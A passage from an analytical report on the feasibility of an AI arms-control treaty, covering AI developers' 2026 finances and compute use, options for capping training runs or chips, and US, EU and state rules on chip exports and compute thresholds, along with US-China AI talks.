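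An AI treaty could offer a similar inducement by reserving advanced chips for members. But the $2.5 million paid for forms and visits, and the chemical companies could go on making nearly everything they sold, so that figure is a poor guide to what it would cost to cap an industry's main product. Monitoring alone would be far more expensive for AI. Cankaya ideally hopes to keep it below 1 per cent of the hardware's cost, but at that level, monitoring $100 billion worth of hardware would cost $1 billion.

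### Investment and revenue in 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have told investors they expect to make a combined $720–740 billion in capital investments in 2026, some of it unrelated to AI (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Amazon alone expects to spend about $220 billion. Its free cash flow, the money left after such investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

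Revenue is much smaller but growing quickly. Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to a summary of the company's filing with the stock market regulator in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

The figures for OpenAI are less reliable. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relays press reports of an investor presentation that put third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion and the operating loss at $10.9 billion. The loss figure comes from one unnamed source. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites other unnamed sources who say OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. That would imply about $35 billion for 2026, which fits the quarterly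 figure reasonably well.

AI revenue is a poor measure of what the public would lose under a limit. Many customers would pay more than they do if they had to, so the benefit to them exceeds the price. But some of the revenue is money that customers used to spend on older software and services.

Share prices do at least reflect expectations about the future. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue, or about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors were evidently paying for growth, and a treaty that stopped new models would probably erase much of that value. But they were valuing profits, which can differ from the public benefit. A company's shares can rise because it has taken customers from a rival, which adds nothing to the public benefit, and the company may earn only a small fee from a cure that its model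 helped to find.

### How developers divide their compute

How much of this a limit would affect depends on what the chips are used for. The most detailed recent figures are in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its total compute bill and the cost of serving customers, but not how it divides the rest, so the research figure in the table is Tom's Hardware's estimate.

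| Developer and period | Serving customers | Training, research and internal use | Final training runs, as a share of research and development compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8 billion | About $5 billion | 9.6% | Press reports and Epoch AI's estimates |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | Unknown | Reported figures |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $2.38 billion | At least $5.93 billion | Not disclosed | Company filing and an outside estimate |
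| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | Not included | $141 million | 22.6% | Company filing and Epoch AI's estimates |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | Not included | $216 million | 12.3% | Company filing and Epoch AI's estimates |

In 2024, OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on compute, of which about $500 million, or about 7 per cent, went to final training runs. If the shares in the table held at Anthropic, final runs would have taken between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion of its $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. Denain and Wu caution that they measured spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

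Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as recommending videos, generating images and modelling proteins.

### Three limits compared

A cap on the largest training runs would leave every existing model in service and might at first improve developers' finances. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion from customers. Tom's Hardware calculates that it kept about 66 cents of each dollar after paying partner fees and the costs of marketing and serving customers. It still made a loss, mainly because of research on its next models. Each developer pays for this research partly because its rivals do, much as each navy built battleships because the others did.

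The savings would come slowly, however, because developers have already ordered the hardware. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, and must pay $69.8 billion of that within a year. It can't cancel most of its largest contracts unless the supplier fails to deliver. If customers stopped coming because the models had stopped improving, Anthropic could end up like the armour makers, and its suppliers and lenders would share the losses.

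The greater loss to civilians is whatever later models would have done for them, and its size depends on the threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, while its spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion a year. A cap at GPT-4.5's level would therefore have allowed GPT-5. It would have taken less from civilians than it seems to imply, and would also have done less for people who feared GPT-5. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to need more compute than GPT-4.5, so the cap might still have had an effect later.

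The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, has proposed a far lower threshold, described in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). The proposal would ban training above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval above $10^{22}$. The ban would start at a hundredth of the compute used in the run that needed 32,000 chips for 90 days. With current methods, developers could adjust their existing models but could not train replacements for today's best ones.

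A cap on total chips would affect the civilian economy much sooner and more widely. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so a freeze at the start of that year would have left about a third of the capacity that existed at the end. Microsoft's finance chief says demand already exceeds supply there, and Anthropic reports the same problem in its filing. Under a cap, developers would probably ration the users who pay least. Free access to Claude would be an obvious thing to cut, and Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spends at most $640 million of compute on it in half a year.

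A freeze would release some of the money now going into data centres, as the naval treaty released money for other uses. But in 1922 the treasuries wanted to stop paying for warships, whereas investors still seem willing to fund AI. In November 2026 they bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares at a price above the range the company had proposed.

A ban on specified military uses would cost civilians least, because companies would lose some defence contracts but could still train and sell the same models to everyone else. No single customer accounted for more than 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (News, *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut*, 2026), so direct sales to the Pentagon were at most a tenth of the total. Anthropic and the Pentagon had clashed over military use earlier that year (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*,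 2026), and the company still grew about thirteenfold. The cost would rise if inspectors had to read civilian companies' records to find the forbidden uses.

| Measure | What civilians keep | What they give up | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest training runs | All existing models, and improvements that need no larger run | Later models above the threshold | Leading developers and their investors |
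| Cap on total chips | Existing models, with less capacity to run them as demand grows | Growth in AI services of every kind | Users who can pay least |
| Ban on specified military uses | Nearly everything | Little, apart from the burden of inspection | Defence contractors |

### Forgone benefits and avoided harms

When Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade. But two months earlier he had argued that slowing down by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to make their systems reliably do what people intend. The first claim deserves some skepticism because he sells the technology. The second goes more against his commercial interest, although a slowdown that bound everyone would also protect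 a company already ahead.

If we take the first claim at face value, we can estimate how much a temporary cap would delay progress. Without a cap, the world gets a hundred years of progress in ten. If a cap delays the speedup by a year, the world gets one ordinary year and nine fast ones, or ninety-one years of progress, and reaches the hundred-year mark about eleven months late. That would hardly matter for most discoveries, but some patients would die during the wait. Under a permanent cap, the world might never get the fast years.

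A limit is worth having, on a simple calculation, if

$$\Delta p \times H > B \times T$$

Here $\Delta p$ is how much the limit lowers the chance of a disaster, $H$ is the harm the disaster would do, $B$ is the benefit lost in each year of delay, and $T$ is the length of the delay in years. Suppose a disaster would cost the equivalent of ten years of world output. If a two-year delay reduced output by 2 per cent each year, the limit would only have to lower the chance of disaster by 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the loss were 50 per cent each year, as it might be if Amodei is right about the speed of progress, the limit would have to lower the chance by 10 percentage points.

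All of these numbers are invented, and the company accounts can't replace them. The accounts give no value for $B$, because they record what customers paid for existing models, not what later ones would be worth. They don't give $\Delta p$ either. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that AI could pose existential risks, but companies have a legal incentive to list every danger they can think of. Anthropic also discloses in the prospectus that it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. Investors bought the shares anyway, so one company can evidently delay training briefly and still attract investment. That may not hold for a long delay that applies to every company.

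The limit might also fail to lower the risk. If a secret programme trained the dangerous model anyway, $\Delta p$ would be close to zero and the public would have given up the benefits for nothing. Governments would also lose different things. The United States would lose tax revenue, investment and a lead over its rivals, while a country with no large AI company would lose mainly the use of later models. Both would be at risk from an accident, wherever it began.

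## What existing controls on AI hardware and models show

No agreement limits how capable AI may become, but governments already have rules that apply to chips and models based on their measured performance. The United States uses such rules to keep its best chips from China, while the European Union and some American states use them to decide which developers must do extra safety work. These rules are a practical test of the claim that AI has nothing a law could measure.

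### How American rules define a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022. BIS mainly measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. It can do twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives the same TPP.

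The first rule covered chips that reached 4,800 TPP and could also exchange 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second. It later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap a year later, when it announced that it would ignore link speed and restrict any chip above the existing performance limit (BIS, 2023). Officials said the new rules would cover the A800 and H800, according to the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily. BIS also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* explains that this second limit was meant to stop buyers from getting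 round the first by using a larger number of smaller chips. Naval negotiators did not need such a rule, because cruisers could not be combined into a battleship.

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the 2023 rules. Its TPP of 2,368 was just under the 2,400 at which a second, lower tier of restrictions began. The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had fast memory, which often matters more for inference. The US government required licences for it in April 2025 and agreed that summer to grant them.

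| Chip | TPP | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Restricted in 2022, being over both limits |
| A800 | 4,992 | Allowed in 2022 because of its slower links; restricted in 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Just under the 2023 limits; needed a licence from 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | Restricted until January 2026, then eligible for a licence |
| MI325X, from Nvidia's competitor AMD | About 20,900 | As H200 |

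Chip designers worked up to the limits in the US Bureau of Industry and Security's export rule, much as navies built cruisers up to the Washington Treaty's 10,000-ton maximum. In both cases the limit changed the designs, but the chips and ships were still useful enough to worry a rival. The Bureau could rewrite its rule within a year, whereas the naval powers had to call a conference to change theirs.

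The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since partly addressed the practice of designing chips to fall just under export limits. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets exporters apply to sell chips to China if the chips have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The chips must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a new chip designed to fall just under these limits would not qualify.

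### Licensed sales and smuggling

Under the January 2026 rule, BIS reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. An exporter may send China no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. This ratio applies to each product separately and doesn't limit China's total stock. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

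Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). China was restricting imports too. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received deliveries in August under Chinese import licences, and that most of each company's American allowance of up to about 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland.

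By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). That would be enough for nearly 19 simultaneous runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. A company with that many chips would need more than nine months to complete one such run.

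These figures are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. If those sales included all 600,000 chips, each would have cost only $4,000, but a server with eight of them was selling in China for about $900,000. Either the count is too high or most of the chips do not appear in that quarter's sales.

On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies, which he said were trying to build their own chips. So for much of 2026, Beijing may have limited H200s in China more tightly than Washington did.

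The extent of smuggling is much less certain. Epoch AI's comparison of Malaysian and Chinese trade records is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling over two years. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American rules forbid it to sell in China, reportedly sold there for almost $3 million each in late October, according to Sen's *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*, which cites Reuters. Such sales suggest that some chips get past the controls. The high price suggests that the controls still limit supply, although strong demand would also raise it.

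Chinese companies have turned to weaker chips they can buy legally. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion, according to the same reports. The orders' value is about fifteen times what Nvidia earned from licensed chips in China that quarter.

### Chips that China rents abroad

Instead of importing AI chips, a Chinese company can rent them in Malaysia and use them over the internet. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, since the owner ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

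A new rule reversed that in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total includes data centres linked to work as one, so an owner can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings. The control also applies after the chips are exported. If a data centre that has served European customers starts renting its chips to a large Chinese customer, its owner may need American permission.

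Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In 90 days, those chips could perform about 2 per cent of a $10^{26}$ FLOP run. The rule is the closest current law comes to measuring a fleet's total tonnage, because it adds up the performance of different chips regardless of what each one is doing. Its one exception based on use is for the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts, which do not need a licence.

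The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because someone might divert them. American-owned companies are exempt. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which are among the figures a treaty register would need.

Washington can impose these controls without China's consent because American companies design most of the chips and other countries want to keep buying them. The laboratory tests take place in the United States, before the chips leave. A treaty would need both China and the United States to admit inspectors to their data centres, and neither has accepted anything similar under the export rules. China's commerce ministry responded to the November rule by promising countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed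 H200 Chips to China* (2026).

### Compute thresholds that trigger duties

Laws on models set thresholds by training compute instead of chip performance. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, about what 3,200 H100s would perform in 90 days on the earlier assumptions. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it against theft, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one.

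California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Those with yearly revenue of more than $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

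Legislators have already tried to close two gaps that would weaken a cap on training runs. California counts compute used for later fine-tuning towards the total, and the preamble to the EU AI Act also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data. Under both laws, thresholds still become less effective as algorithms improve, although the European Commission can change the EU threshold.

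None of these laws sets a maximum. A developer that trains a model ten times larger than the threshold must do more paperwork and testing but does not need permission to start. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model in response to a serious risk, but size alone does not make a model illegal. The European Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the users a rival would most want to limit.

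The record of enforcement is too short to show much. The Commission's power to fine these developers dates only from August 2026. The fines can reach 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company that spends billions on compute. Such penalties may be enough to make developers publish a document, but that would not show whether a developer would obey an order to abandon its most valuable model.

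The United States also tried to control the export of model weights. A January 2025 rule covered the weights of unpublished models trained with at least $10^{26}$ FLOP. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed most of it in November 2026. The United States kept and extended its controls on chips but dropped the one on weights. Industry and allied governments had objected to the whole rule, so the decision to drop the control on weights was not simply a judgement that files are harder to control than hardware.

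### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel to notify each other of incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes both official accounts. The American account describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The Chinese account says the countries can discuss risks and benefits and jointly prevent misuse, and that "AI must be kept under human control".

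Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. He said the wider aim of American policy towards China was "to de-risk, not to decouple", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

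Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the next day that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, points out that no written statement released after the talks included this. It is unclear from Bessent's account what counts as a major operation, or whether an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds counts as involved.

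Lonergan does not consider the September arrangements arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI development and include no way to verify or enforce compliance. She compares them with the voluntary measures that the United States and the Soviet Union used to reduce the risk of accidental war. The November understanding goes further by ruling out some conduct, but it doesn't limit AI development either. Vaynman and Volpe recommend restricting conduct for technologies that states can't inspect.

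### Why neither government wants a slowdown

Trump said after the Shenzhen summit that he would accept "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He believes that the United States is well ahead and that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent added that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models and that the best defense was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. VOA also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

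Beijing's official statements are more favourable to cooperation, but its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. The commerce ministry responded to the chip rules by invoking China's sovereignty, security and development interests. A Fudan University scholar stated the objection to a treaty more directly in an opinion piece for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. He warned that Washington could use the language of arms control to lock its existing advantage into international rules, and wrote that China would not give up its right to develop advanced technologies. But he supported shared incident reporting and tests of whether AI agents exceed their permissions.

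Japan had a similar complaint in 1922 but doubted that it could afford a naval race, whereas neither AI power appears to feel that it must stop racing. The American government expects to win, and the Chinese government has reason to think that it can catch up and that a limit agreed now would keep it from doing so.

### Is politics a better explanation than dual use?

These reasons have little to do with whether an inspector could tell military from civilian AI. The United States and China also have no treaty limiting their nuclear warheads, and dual use cannot explain that, because warheads have no civilian use. This suggests that dual use is not the main obstacle to an AI treaty between them.

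The history of the H200 also favours a political explanation. Trump allowed its sale in December 2025 after meeting Xi, although the chip had not become any less useful to an army. When BIS issued its November 2026 rule on remote access, it took the unusual step of announcing that it had done so at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale thinks suggests disagreement within the government. Officials in Washington have changed what they restrict far more often than changes in the technology required.

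But dual use helps create the political opposition to limits. The trillions of dollars that Trump does not want to destroy are mostly the expected value of civilian AI, and a cap on battleships put no comparable sum at risk. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that a country's political and economic system, as well as the technology itself, affects how easily military and civilian uses can be told apart. If the state can direct private companies, or if military and civilian industries are closely connected, a rival has less reason to believe that technology labeled civilian is only for civilian use.

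From the 1990s, American policy was to approve exports to China for civilian use and refuse those that would directly and significantly strengthen China's armed forces. Kot finds that American officials lost confidence in this distinction as Xi tied companies and the military more closely to the state, so they began restricting exports to the whole country. His account explains why the same chip can seem harmless in the Netherlands and dangerous in China. He acknowledges that it rests on one case, and it does not explain why Washington later relaxed the rules for the H200 chip when China's system had not changed.

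Politics therefore explains the absence of a treaty today better than dual use does, but a treaty might still be unworkable if the politics changed. Dual use would matter most once both governments wanted a limit and had to decide whose inspectors could enter which data centres. No publicly known negotiation between them has got that far.
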